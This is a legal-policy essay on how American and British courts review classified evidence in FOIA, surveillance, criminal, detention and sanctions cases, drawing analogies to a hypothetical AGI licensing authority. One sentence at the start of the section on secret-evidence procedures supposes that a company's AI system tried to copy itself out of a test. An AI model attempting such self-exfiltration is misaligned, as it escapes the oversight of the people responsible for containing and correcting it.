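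Secrecy may not be the whole explanation either, because judges seem to trust agencies unusually far even in FOIA cases with no military or intelligence secret at stake. Perlin also describes a 2002 study by Paul Verkuil, who had expected courts to uphold agencies in 40 to 50% of FOIA cases because they review those cases independently. He found that they did so in about 90%, and in 89% when he removed the Exemption 1 cases. Another researcher estimated that courts usually uphold between 60 and 70% of agency decisions.

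There is less evidence about the effect of judges reading the documents in private. Perlin found that judges did so in only a small percentage of her cases, and that reading them had no significant effect on the result. But she reports that Mart and Ginsburg identified it as a possible influence. Neither finding shows whether reading changes judges' minds, because judges choose when to read. Some may read because the affidavit already looks doubtful, and others to reassure themselves before ruling for the government. A fair test would require judges to read the documents in randomly chosen cases.

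The win rates cover a tiny and unusual share of disputes. Agencies received 818,271 FOIA requests in the 2017 fiscal year, and requesters filed 651 lawsuits. If agencies gave up their weak claims before judgment, they could win almost every remaining case even if judges did not favour them. Perlin doubts that agencies do this. She estimates that when requesters appeal within the agency, the CIA backs down, at least in part, on about 0.7% of its Exemption 1 claims, and the National Security Agency on about 0.2%. But she has no figures for how often agencies back down after a lawsuit begins, and she left out cases in which the government released more records voluntarily.

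That gap matters because Schulhofer thinks lawsuits free many documents without a court order. Officials look at the file again when they are sued, and they often settle by releasing part of it. More than 100,000 pages came out in lawsuits over the abuse of detainees overseas. Perlin opens with a similar example. The *Washington Post* asked in 1981 for records of the failed mission to rescue American hostages in Tehran, and years later the court appointed an outside lawyer to examine a sample. The Pentagon then reconsidered and released many documents, including the text of an Associated Press news story. A study that counts only judgments would miss most of these releases. A win rate also can't show how often the withheld documents deserved their classification, because someone would have to read them to find out.

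### A trade paper and a drone memorandum

Two appeals decided within a year of each other show when requesters can obtain the government's reasoning. The first began when the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group, asked the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative for papers from talks on a free-trade area covering 34 countries in the Americas. The dispute narrowed to one paper, which gave the American interpretation of the phrase "in like circumstances". Under the draft agreement, that phrase would help determine whether a government had treated a foreign investor worse than a local one. American negotiators had already shared the paper with the other governments.

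In a 2007 ruling that Schulhofer cites, the trial judge held that the agency could not withhold the whole document if parts of it could be released separately. In 2012 he ordered the agency to release the paper because he did not find its account of the harm plausible. Trade officials had said that disclosure would break an understanding among the negotiating countries and make it harder for the United States to take a different view of the phrase later. The D.C. Circuit reversed him in June 2013, years after the talks had broken down. The appeal judges thought courts were badly placed to second-guess a prediction about how other governments would react, and they accepted the agency's explanation.

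The drone case concerned Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen whom the United States killed in Yemen in September 2011. Officials described him as a leader of al-Qaeda's branch there. In July 2010 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which gives the executive branch authoritative legal advice, had concluded in a memorandum that the government could lawfully kill him. *The New York Times* and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued for records of the legal reasoning and lost in the trial court in January 2013.

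Officials, however, had publicly defended the legality of such killings, as Attorney General Eric Holder did in a 2012 speech. Early in 2013, a Justice Department white paper making much the same legal argument leaked to the press, and the department then released it officially. In *New York Times v. Department of Justice* (2014), the Second Circuit compared the white paper with the memorandum and held that the government had given up its right to keep the legal analysis secret. The court published a redacted version of the memorandum that June, leaving out the intelligence about al-Awlaki.

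In 2012 the same court had reversed an order to disclose parts of two other OLC memoranda (Department of Justice's *Court Decisions*), and in 2015 it let the government withhold further memoranda on targeted killing. The 2014 release depended on the judges being able to separate the legal argument from the secret facts, and on senior officials having already made the argument public. In the trade case, the predicted harm came from disclosure itself, and no official statement had made that harm less likely.

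Leaks alone do not count as official disclosure, and information from other official sources may not count either. In 2014 a Senate committee published a report that mentioned the CIA's "operational control" over fourteen detainees who had been moved to Guantanamo Bay. A lawyer for one of them asked the CIA for related records. The agency identified three documents and gave a Glomar response about anything still classified. The D.C. Circuit upheld that response in *Connell v. CIA* (Judge Garcia, 2024).

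These rules discourage candour. If the AGI body published a detailed legal justification for shutting down a system, it might have to release the longer memorandum behind that justification, which it could more easily withhold if it had said nothing. Even if it released the memorandum, the company would probably get the body's interpretation of its powers but not the test results that led the body to use them.

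### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

In September 2026 Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, ruled on a request by the ACLU and other groups for an Office of Legal Counsel memorandum said to justify American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The strikes had killed 234 people. The administration had said that it could not release its legal justification because of the implications for national security (ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026)), but the ruling concerned privileges for internal advice. Engelmayer held that the Defense Department had treated the memorandum as its "working law" on the strikes, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), and so could not withhold it as deliberation or as a lawyer's confidential advice.

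*Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that the judge's 66-page decision gave the government two weeks to send him the memorandum to read in private. He did not order its publication. He also wanted to know who had seen it, because it might still qualify as closely held advice to the president. An AGI body could face the same argument for disclosure if its staff applied a secret legal opinion to every licence application. That argument defeats privileges for internal advice, but it would not by itself defeat a proper classification.

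The most instructive decision for an AGI authority may be one from April 2026 involving the law firm Husch Blackwell. The firm had asked the Commerce Department for the final proposals to put certain foreign companies on an export-restrictions list, documents that come close to giving the reasons for a regulatory decision. After asking for further argument, the judge accepted that release would reveal intelligence targets and capabilities, enforcement priorities and how officials made national-security decisions (FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026)). The department also won on a separate ground, because a statute protects export-control information. If Congress wrote a similar statute for AI licensing, the authority could withhold similar documents even if a judge doubted their classification.

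In July 2025, the D.C. Circuit let the government rely on Exemption 1 although it had not met some of the procedural requirements in the classification order. A privacy group had asked six agencies for records on surveillance involving 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees, including any decisions to reveal their names in intelligence reports. All six gave Glomar responses, according to Judge Millett's opinion (2025). Notice & Comment's *FOIA and Classification Procedures* explains that the court distinguished procedures officials must follow before a classification is valid from duties that arise only once the information is classified. Failing in one of the later duties does not undo the classification. The 1974 requirement of procedural correctness still applies, but only to the first group.

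Some judges did examine the disputed material themselves instead of relying only on the agency's affidavits. In *Hettena v. CIA* (2025), about the agency's internal report on a prisoner's death in Iraq, the trial judge read the full report. The D.C. Circuit (2025) then read it too and held a closed hearing with CIA representatives. It concluded that most of the redactions were lawful, which the requester did not dispute. In March 2026 a judge in western New York refused to reconsider his order for private review in another CIA case, even though the agency had given a Glomar response. But in February a Washington judge declined to read CIA records about a former employee whose daughter had requested them. The judge found the agency's reasons for continued secrecy plausible, although two of the records were more than 50 years old (Mulvey (2026), in *Court opinions issued Feb. 4, 2026*).

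### Fragments and independent judgment

The best argument for deference is the mosaic theory, which holds that a judge sees one document while an intelligence service sees thousands. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the requesters asked how much the CIA had paid in legal fees. The D.C. Circuit saw no obvious danger in the figures, but accepted that they might help someone identify a covert transaction when combined with other small leads. A judge who read the fee records in private could not have spotted that risk, because the other leads were not in those records. The theory could apply with some force to AI test results, since a rival could learn from a series of scores which training methods worked, even if a single score revealed little.

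Schulhofer mainly objects that nobody can disprove such a claim. He cites a 2004 ruling by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, which let the CIA withhold even information it had taken from public sources, because its own reviewers might miss a clue that a foreign intelligence service would catch. That reasoning would let an agency withhold almost anything. He also stresses that Congress heard the argument about expertise in 1974 and still chose independent review, partly because it believed that officials classified documents to protect themselves. A 1981 case gives that suspicion some support. After a judge ordered the FBI to disclose classified passages, the bureau decided that it could do so without harm, according to the Department of Justice's own guide to the exemption.

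Schulhofer knows of no FOIA disclosure that damaged national security, and no leak from a court's handling of the files. He concedes that judges have used their powers with restraint, so this record cannot show what bolder review would do. But Congress asked judges to give weight to expert predictions and then decide for themselves, which they can't do if they must accept any plausible prediction.

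A judge could test a mosaic claim by asking the agency, in private if necessary, which other facts would make a harmless detail dangerous. In the legal-fees case, the judge could have asked the CIA what leads an adversary was likely to have. Perlin proposes that affidavits should also state how probable the predicted harm is. An official's estimate might be little better than a guess, but it would distinguish a likely harm from a merely imaginable one, and the judge could ask what it was based on.

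## Procedures for testing secret evidence in court, 1978 to 2026

A judge who questions the CIA in private still hears only the CIA's answers. Suppose an AGI body gives a judge a classified report that a company's system tried to copy itself out of a test. The company might know that an engineer had told the system to do that, but it can't tell the judge because it has not seen the report, and the judge has no reason to ask. In *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, Chamberlain (2026) restates for the English High Court the ordinary rule that a court must ignore one party's material unless the other parties have had a chance to see it and respond. Legislators and judges have made several exceptions since 1978, each with its own substitute for the excluded party.

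### Surveillance evidence, 1978

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 governs wiretapping for intelligence purposes inside the United States. People seldom learn that the government has overheard them unless it wants to use the recordings against them. They can then ask a court to exclude the evidence or to show them the surveillance application. Under section 1806(f), if the Attorney General swears that disclosure or an adversary hearing would harm national security, the judge reviews the application and order in their absence and excludes the evidence if the surveillance was unlawful.

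No one opposes the government's arguments about the secret papers. The judge may show the other side parts of the papers only if she cannot decide accurately otherwise. In 2014 a trial judge in Chicago ordered the government to show the papers to a terrorism suspect's security-cleared lawyers, but the Seventh Circuit reversed her. Judge Ilana Rovner agreed with the reversal but pointed out that a defendant who thinks officials lied in a warrant application normally has to identify the false statement, which he cannot do without reading the application.

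The section 1806(f) procedure also applies in regulatory proceedings. The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. China Telecom (Americas) Corporation* (2022) describes how the government asked a trial judge to rule, in private, that its surveillance was lawful after the company opposed the use of the classified material before the Federal Communications Commission. An AGI body with intercepted messages could presumably do the same. The judge would decide only whether officials had obtained the messages lawfully, not whether they supported the body's claims. Also in 2022, the Supreme Court held that section 1806(f) does not displace the state secrets privilege.

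### Criminal trials, 1980

Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) in 1980, partly to stop "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets at trial so that prosecutors will drop the charges. The Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024) sets out the steps. A defendant who expects to reveal classified information must describe it in advance. The judge then holds a closed hearing, with both sides present, on whether the defendant may use it.

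If the defendant may use the classified evidence, prosecutors can propose a substitute, either a summary or a statement admitting the facts that the evidence would have proved. For example, if a defendant says that a named CIA officer in a particular city approved what he did, prosecutors might offer to admit that an American official approved it, leaving out the name and the city. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".

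If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure by filing a sworn objection. The judge must then dismiss the indictment, unless dismissal would not serve the interests of justice. In that case, the judge grants lesser relief, such as dismissing particular charges or ruling against the government on the issue the secret concerns. Prosecutors can appeal before trial begins.

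Defence lawyers generally need security clearances to read the classified material, and judges have sometimes barred them from sharing it with an uncleared defendant. The procedure is more one-sided earlier, when prosecutors decide what to hand over. Prosecutors may ask the judge privately for permission to delete passages or give the defence only a summary. The judge must then decide what would help the defence without hearing from its lawyers, who know their case better.

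### Cleared lawyers at Guantánamo

In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in federal court. Much of the evidence against them was classified. Trial judges in Washington let the prisoners' lawyers obtain security clearances and read it at a secure site, but the lawyers could not share it with their clients.

The trial court's 2008 rules required the government to give classified evidence to the prisoner's security-cleared lawyer and an adequate substitute to the prisoner, unless the judge allowed an exception. In 2009, the D.C. Circuit tightened the rules by requiring a judge to make three findings before ordering the government to show a secret document to a lawyer: that the document was material, that the lawyer needed it for the court to review the detention properly, and that no alternative would do. The government could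 also stop relying on a document, but it might then have too little evidence left to justify holding the prisoner.

The case of Huzaifa Parhat, a Uighur from western China, shows what a cleared lawyer can contribute. The military had classed him as an enemy combatant, based largely on intelligence documents containing unsourced accusations. His lawyers argued that some of the accusations came from the Chinese government, which was hostile to Uighurs. In June 2008 the D.C. Circuit found this argument credible and held that the evidence was not enough. Parhat's lawyers could challenge the documents using their text and public knowledge about China. But if a document had placed him at a training camp on a certain day, they could not have asked him where he was.

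### Advisers to the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves wiretaps under FISA, normally hears only from the government. In 2015, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the mass collection of phone records, Congress gave it outside advisers called amici curiae (friends of the court). The presiding judges choose at least five people eligible for security clearances. As of April 2026, the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title required the court to appoint one when a case raised a novel or significant question of law, unless the court found the appointment inappropriate.

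Congress allowed the court to pay the advisers in 2018 and changed their role in April 2024. The court must now normally appoint one when it reviews the rules for surveillance that targets foreigners abroad, but advisers may address only the issues that the court specifies. Separate lawyers must examine applications to wiretap an American, identify weaknesses in the evidence and recommend whether the judge should approve the applications. Their review comes closer to having an opponent challenge the government's facts than anything in the 2015 law.

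The advisers still represent nobody. They see the papers that the court considers relevant, and classified papers only as far as national security permits. The government need not give them privileged material. The advisers have no right to appeal, because the court decides which legal questions go to the review court above it. The judge has strong leverage over the government, though, because she can refuse to approve the wiretap if it will not answer her questions.

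This court's advisers may be technical experts as well as lawyers. If Congress copied this arrangement for an AGI body, a judge could ask an independent engineer whether a secret test result supported the body's conclusion. The engineer would not know what the company's staff knew about the system, but could spot a badly designed test.

### Special advocates in Britain

British courts allow a lawyer, called a special advocate, to oppose the government throughout the secret part of a case. Parliament introduced special advocates for immigration appeals in a 1997 Act and later used them in terrorism cases. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that judges could not adopt secret hearings for ordinary damages claims without legislation, and ministers then asked Parliament to legislate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Legislative Scrutiny* that the evidence of need had not persuaded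 it, but the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended the system to civil cases in the higher courts.

In a closed material procedure, the judge can base her decision on evidence that one party never sees. A security-cleared barrister, called a special advocate, reads that evidence and argues first that the government could safely disclose more of it, then that it does not prove the government's case. The government's chief legal advisers appoint the advocate, nearly always following the excluded party's choice. If the judge orders disclosure and ministers refuse, she can stop them from relying on the material or require them to concede a point.

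Once the advocate has read the secret evidence, she may not consult the excluded party or his ordinary lawyers without permission, as the Ministry of Justice's *Closed Material Procedure* (2024) explains. They can still write to her, but they have to guess what would be useful. Since 2016 government lawyers have been able to approve a message from the advocate without involving the judge, so in practice she may have to show her opponents the question she wants to ask.

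In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that detained terrorism suspects must know enough about the allegations against them to instruct their advocates effectively. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this ruling later that year in *AF (No. 3)* to suspects living under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts. The government could keep its sources and detailed evidence secret, but it could not rest its case mainly on allegations the suspect had never heard.

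This minimum disclosure is not required in every case. An immigration officer who had lost his security clearance was denied it in 2011, while an Iranian bank under financial restrictions obtained it in 2015. In March 2026 Chamberlain refused to create an intermediate level of disclosure for cases below the threshold. The claimant was a solicitor whom police had detained on his return from a family holiday (UK Human Rights Blog's *Policing Disclosure* (2026)). A British company that lost an AI licence could cite the bank's case, but an American company could not rely on European human rights law.

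### How the British system has worked

The government makes most of the requests for closed procedures. In the year to June 2025, ministers made 12 of the 13 applications, and judges allowed closed procedures in 16 cases, some of them on older applications (Ministry of Justice, *Report on the use of closed material procedure*, 2026). The previous year there were 38 applications and 28 approvals (Ministry of Justice, February 2026). The year before that there were nine applications, one of which covered 51 claims against the Northern Irish police (Ministry of Justice, *Report on the Use of Closed Material Procedure*, 2024). Judges revoked none of their approvals in those three years. The totals do not show how often judges refused an application or how often an advocate changed the result. The cases include challenges by the investment firm LetterOne and the chipmaker Nexperia to orders under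 Britain's investment-security law. These challenges are fairly similar to a dispute over an AI licence.

Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, carried out the official review, the *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). According to the ministry's summary, he found that the Act was meeting its objectives and that most of the fears Parliament heard about it had not come true. He also made 20 recommendations, several about support for the advocates.

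The advocates were less satisfied. Thirty-three of them had sent Ouseley a joint submission about the system's problems (UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021)). In April 2024, when the government still had not responded to his review, 25 advocates said they could not in good conscience accept new appointments. Their pay rates had not changed since 2001. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), by an advocate who had already made the same decision, accepts that secret hearings are inevitably somewhat unfair but argues that poor support made them more unfair than necessary.

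Ministers responded that May. They agreed to let advocates file their own secret grounds of challenge and promised a searchable database of secret judgments, since advocates had been relying on memory to find relevant rulings. They refused to let advocates attend settlement talks, arguing that the talks concern the open case and take place in insecure rooms. In *Washed-up* (2024), Angus McCullough, an advocate who had pressed for the review for years, described his reaction as "profound disappointment".

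The worst known breakdown came in January 2026. Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantánamo, is suing the British government, alleging that its intelligence agencies sent the CIA questions to ask him under torture. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, had acted in a similar case that the government settled. She used her secret files from that case to argue for wider disclosure in al-Libi's, and in December 2025 Chamberlain ruled for her. Lawyers at the Secret Intelligence Service then pressed for the files and discussed reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator.

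On January 20, government staff went to Toney's chambers while she was out, searched her safe and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. One of the staff belonged to the legal team defending against al-Libi's claim. Chamberlain found that the intelligence officers had not acted for an improper purpose and that none of the defendants' lawyers had read her notes. He also held that advocates need permission to reuse secret papers in another case. But he found no basis for suspecting Toney of misconduct, and he criticised the office that supports special advocates for not resisting the demand. That office is supposed to be independent, but the government's legal department employs its staff. The department's head apologised for a "collective failure", and Toney got the files back in February.

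Advocates, like cleared counsel in the United States, need a security clearance to do their job, and the government they oppose controls clearances. If an AGI body could influence who kept a clearance, a company would have reason to doubt that its lawyer felt free to argue hard.

### Proposals for American civil cases

CIPA does not cover civil suits. In January 2008 Senators Edward Kennedy, Arlen Specter and Patrick Leahy introduced the State Secrets Protection Act, which borrowed from it. The bill would have required judges to examine the evidence behind a privilege claim and allowed them to let cleared lawyers take part. It would also have required the government to provide an unclassified substitute where possible. If the government was the defendant and refused, the judge would have decided the disputed point against it.

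Attorney General Michael Mukasey objected that the bill would transfer national security decisions from the executive to judges, and warned of a veto. Supporters replied that judges already handled secrets safely in criminal and FOIA cases. A Senate committee approved a version in 2008 and a House committee approved one in 2009, but neither chamber passed the bill. Later attempts in the House also failed. In its 2024 paper, the Congressional Research Service again listed a civil version of CIPA as an option for Congress.

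The Justice Department still opposes comparing private lawsuits with FOIA and criminal cases. In December 2025, defending the FBI against a surveillance suit by Muslim Californians, Solicitor General D. John Sauer argued in *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* that the existing statutes deal with different problems. In a FOIA case the judge decides only whether a record is properly classified. In a criminal case prosecutors can drop the charges if a trial would be too dangerous, but the government "cannot unilaterally forgo" a private lawsuit.

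The government can, however, concede or settle a civil case, and the trial judge in *Reynolds* was willing to hold it liable for damages when it withheld evidence. A general rule of this kind would allow a civil form of graymail, in which someone with a weak claim about a real secret programme could make the government choose between paying and revealing the programme. If the claimant sought a court order instead of money, the government might have to abandon a lawful operation because it could not safely defend it.

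A company challenging the loss of its licence is in a better position to ask for something like CIPA, because the AGI body, like a prosecutor, would have started the dispute by acting against the company. The body could withdraw its decision, or give up one secret ground and defend the rest. If it was right about the danger, withdrawing would be harder than dropping a charge, because the company could then run the system again. A judge could make the choice easier by keeping the suspension in force for a short time while the body prepared a fuller summary or made a new decision based on evidence it was willing to share.

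## Agency decisions defended with classified records, 1981 to 2014

Congress has never passed a civil version of CIPA, so a company that lost its licence over secret evidence would have to rely on more general law. Most of that law comes from disputes over visas, terrorist lists, pilots and foreign investors, in which an agency defended its decision with evidence the other side had not seen. In the earliest leading case, the judges did not see the evidence either.

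### The bunkers at West Loch

In the 1970s the Navy decided to move weapons stored around Oahu, Hawaii, to West Loch, and built 48 earth-covered bunkers there. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires a federal agency to write a detailed environmental impact statement when it proposes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The agency must publish the statement, except for anything that FOIA lets it withhold. After a preliminary assessment, the Navy concluded that the bunkers would have no significant effect, so it did not write a statement.

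Local groups sued in March 1978, arguing that the Navy had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident so close to three air facilities and the effects of radiation on a populated area. The Navy agreed that the bunkers could hold nuclear weapons, but its own rules forbade it to confirm or deny that they did. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suggested that the Navy publish a "hypothetical" statement describing what would happen if it stored nuclear weapons at West Loch, without admitting that it would.

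The Supreme Court rejected this solution in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that Congress had tied publication to FOIA, that Exemption 1 covered information about the storage of nuclear weapons, and that judges could not make the Navy write a document that no statute mentioned.

The Navy still had to consider the environmental consequences if it proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, and Rehnquist thought that Defense Department regulations could fairly be read to require a full impact statement for internal use. But only such a proposal would trigger that duty, and the groups could not prove there was one because the Navy could neither confirm nor deny it. Whether the Navy had obeyed the law was therefore "beyond judicial scrutiny". Rehnquist compared the case to *Totten* and *Reynolds*. He did not discuss whether the trial judge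 could have found out privately if there was a proposal.

Justices Harry Blackmun and William Brennan agreed with the result but stated the duty more firmly. They said that it came from the Act itself, which makes no exception for secret projects, and that the military must release any unclassified parts of a statement that it can separate from the rest. Blackmun thought the internal statement especially important when the public could not take part in the decision, but the groups had no way to find out whether the Navy had written one. In 1982 a federal judge in California applied the ruling to another naval weapons site, in a case summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Laine v. Weinberger* (1982).

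Congress might similarly require an AGI body to assess the dangers of a new system before training it. If the training plan were classified, the reasoning in *Catholic Action* suggests that the body would still have to write the assessment, but outsiders could not get a court to check whether it had.

### Four refused visas

People who lose a visa, a bank account or a licence know the government has acted against them, so an agency can't defend the decision by refusing to confirm or deny it. The agency has to give the court a reason, and if that reason is classified, it may offer to show it only to the judge. The D.C. Circuit considered such an offer in *Abourezk v. Reagan* (1986).

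In late 1983 the State Department refused visas to Nicaragua's interior minister, to a former Italian general who had become a peace activist, and to two Cuban women who were experts on family law. Americans who had invited them to speak sued under the APA. The trial judge found the government's public explanation "entirely conclusory". He then read three classified affidavits and, based on them, ruled for the government.

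The appeals court set his decision aside, mainly because the department might have used one part of the immigration statute to escape limits that Congress had put on another. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, also expressed "grave concern" about the affidavits. She wrote that the "firmly held main rule" bars a court from deciding who wins on the basis of ex parte submissions it has read in camera.

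Ginsburg allowed few exceptions. A judge may read a document privately to rule on a claim of privilege, and Congress may authorise private reading by statute, as it did in FOIA. Otherwise she would let a judge rely on secret evidence only in the most extraordinary circumstances, and she knew of one example in her court's own rulings, a 1984 suit against the FBI. There the government had formally claimed the state secrets privilege, shown compelling security concerns and disclosed publicly whatever it safely could. It had done none of this in the visa cases, and she told the trial judge to give the plaintiffs as much of the decisive evidence as security allowed. The Supreme Court divided evenly in 1987, which left her ruling in place, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Should US visas be denied because of `red' ties?*

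### The terrorist list

Congress created a much larger exception in 1996. Under 8 U.S.C. 1189, the Secretary of State may list a foreign group as a terrorist organisation if its terrorism threatens American security. Banks must then block the group's money, its representatives may not enter the country, and anyone who knowingly gives it material support commits a crime. The Secretary may rely on press stories, hearsay and classified information. The statute gave the group no warning and no chance to comment. The group had 30 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the listing, but government lawyers could privately show the judges the classified part of the record.

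The judges apply the APA's usual grounds, with one addition. They may set a listing aside for lack of evidence only if it lacks substantial support in the record as a whole "or in classified information submitted to the court". Read literally, those words mean that secret evidence alone can be enough to uphold a listing.

The People's Mojahedin of Iran, an opposition group, challenged its listing and lost in 1999. The court held that a foreign organisation without property or a presence in the United States had no constitutional rights there. It considered only whether the Secretary, "on the face of things", had enough information to reach her conclusion.

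Later that year the Secretary renewed the listing and added the National Council of Resistance of Iran as another name for the same group. The government thereby lost its best argument, that the People's Mojahedin had no presence in the United States. The council had an office in Washington's National Press Building and claimed a small bank account, and the Secretary had found that the two organisations were one. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit therefore had to decide what the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take property without due process of law, required for both.

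The judges used a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case on disability benefits. A court applying it weighs how much the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. The judges accepted that national security affected what the Secretary had to reveal, but they did not see why it should keep her from revealing anything until after she had listed the group. As an example, they drafted a short notice telling a group that the Secretary was considering listing it, that she would use classified information as well as an attached unclassified record, and that it could send in its own evidence. The government had not explained how such a notice would do any harm.

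The court held that the Secretary must normally give this notice in advance, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept a written reply. She could delay these steps until after the listing if she showed a particular need, and she never had to disclose the classified evidence. But the judges left both groups on the list while she reconsidered, because of security concerns and because the listings were due to expire that October.

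Another part of the ruling shows how secrecy weakens ordinary APA review. In 1997 the State Department had declined to treat the council as an alias. The council cited *State Farm* and argued that an agency must explain a change of position, and that, as far as it could tell, the only new evidence was an FBI agent's second-hand statement about fundraising. The judges replied that they could "neither confirm nor deny" that nothing else was new, since they had also read the classified material. They added that if the record had not changed, the Secretary might have owed an explanation, but perhaps only to the court. An AGI body that approved a system one year and banned it the next could give a similar answer, and the company would not know whether the secret file contained anything new.

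The court upheld the People's Mojahedin's listing again in 2003. In July 2008 the group asked to come off the list because its circumstances had changed, and the Secretary refused. In July 2010, according to Georgetown Law's *People's Mojahedin Org. of Iran v. U.S. Department of State*, the court found that the department had again given the group inadequate process because the group had not seen the unclassified evidence in time to answer it. The court told the department to reconsider.

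The judges in the D.C. Circuit's *People's Mojahedin Organization v. United States Department of State* (2010) disagreed about how far a listing could rest on classified evidence. Judge Karen Henderson wrote that the classified part of the record gave the Secretary's decision substantial support, and she stressed the word "or" in the statute. The majority pointed out that none of the court's earlier rulings on the list had decided whether due process would permit a listing that depended critically on undisclosed evidence, because the unclassified evidence had been enough in those cases.

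The department then took so long to reconsider that the group went back to court. In June 2012 the judges gave Secretary of State Hillary Clinton four months to decide and warned that they would otherwise cancel the listing, according to the American Society of International Law. She removed the group from the list on September 28, 2012. That was more than eleven years after the group first won on due process grounds, though the court had upheld the listing in between.

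### Two pilots

Congress had expressly allowed secret evidence in challenges to the terrorist list. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit decided that an agency could use such evidence without a statute like that. The Federal Aviation Administration had revoked the American certificates of two Saudi pilots after the Transportation Security Administration concluded that they threatened aviation security. The pilots could reply in writing but could not see the classified intelligence behind that conclusion. The judges read it privately and found that it supported the revocation.

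In Jifry v. FAA (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that a court has inherent authority to read classified material ex parte when it reviews an agency's decision. Judge Ginsburg had treated this as a rare exception in Abourezk v. Reagan (1986). The Jifry court assumed, without deciding, that foreigners living abroad had some right to due process, and concluded that a chance to reply in writing and the court's own private review would satisfy it.

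An AGI body could cite *Jifry* if the law creating it did not mention classified records. The case is also the closest of this group to the loss of a licence. But an American company would have a much stronger claim to due process than the pilots did, and could argue that the procedure used for them was inadequate for a company that might have to close.

### The charity in Oregon

The Ninth Circuit's *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012) is the fullest treatment of what an American organisation can expect when an agency defends a decision with classified records. The charity, based in Ashland, Oregon, ran prayer houses and distributed religious books. Organisations called Al Haramain existed in dozens of countries, and by early 2004 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury's sanctions office, had listed six of them as supporters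 of terrorism.

On February 19, 2004, OFAC froze the Oregon charity's assets while it investigated, without giving reasons. Over the next months, OFAC sent the charity some unclassified documents without explaining their relevance, and asked for a copy of a Koran that the charity had distributed. The charity had to guess what it was accused of. It defended the donation that concerned OFAC, more than $150,000 that it had passed to Al Haramain's Saudi organisation for Chechnya, but it also defended its distribution of Korans, which turned out not to be at issue.

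OFAC formally listed the charity that September. A press release accused it of supporting Chechen fighters, while the official letter merely cited the parts of the president's order that contained all the general grounds for listing anyone. The charity asked OFAC to reconsider in early 2005, received no decision and sued in August 2007. Only in February 2008, four years after the freeze, did OFAC state its reasons in full. It gave three:

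- Aqeel Al-Aqil, a founder whom OFAC had listed, owned or controlled the charity.
- Soliman Al-Buthe, a board member whom OFAC had also listed, owned or controlled it.
- The charity had supported al-Qaeda and other listed parties as a branch of the Saudi organisation.

The judges rejected the claim about Al-Aqil because he had resigned almost a year before the freeze and nothing showed he had been involved since. They held that substantial evidence supported the other two claims. They admitted the unclassified evidence was "not overwhelming", but their review was extremely deferential, and after also reading the classified record they were confident in that conclusion.

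The court was much less satisfied with the procedure. OFAC did not have to warn the charity before freezing its money, because the charity might have moved it. But OFAC then had ample time to send a short, complete statement of its three reasons. Its press release gave only one of them, and came seven months late. OFAC argued that the charity had guessed some of the reasons correctly, but the court held that a chance to guess did not replace notice. OFAC did not claim that giving its reasons would have harmed national security, and its lawyer conceded at the hearing that it could have given them.

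The charity also argued that OFAC could not use classified evidence without disclosing it. The judges called this overreaching, because the government would have to either leave a supporter of terrorism alone or show it the evidence. Every federal court to consider the argument in similar cases had rejected it. But the judges accepted a narrower version of the argument, that OFAC should have considered ways to reduce the unfairness, such as providing an unclassified summary or letting a cleared lawyer read the evidence under a protective order.

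The court reasoned that a group that doesn't know what the evidence concerns can't correct even a simple mistake, and that OFAC would benefit from the correction. It also found that neither measure would endanger security, because an unclassified summary by definition contains nothing classified and a lawyer with a security clearance already has permission to read secrets. OFAC objected mainly to the work involved, given how many people it listed. The court replied that few of them were American or asked for such help, and that OFAC had produced a three-page summary for another charity.

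The judges did not make either measure compulsory in every case. Sometimes the subject itself is secret, so that any summary would reveal it, and sometimes the government has good reason to keep a document even from a cleared lawyer. An agency must weigh the nature of the information, the threat and the ways in which the accused party might be helped to respond. OFAC had violated due process by not trying. (The court also held that freezing the assets without a warrant had violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures, and sent that issue back to the trial judge.)

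Even so, the charity stayed on the list. A court normally sets aside an agency's decision only if the error did harm, and the judges required the charity to prove that harm. It had to show that with proper notice and better access it could, and plausibly would, have answered in a way that changed the result. After "viewing the record as a whole, including the classified information", the judges concluded that it had not shown this. The charity had known about the Chechen donation and had not persuaded OFAC that the donation was innocent, and it could do nothing about its origins in the wider organisation.

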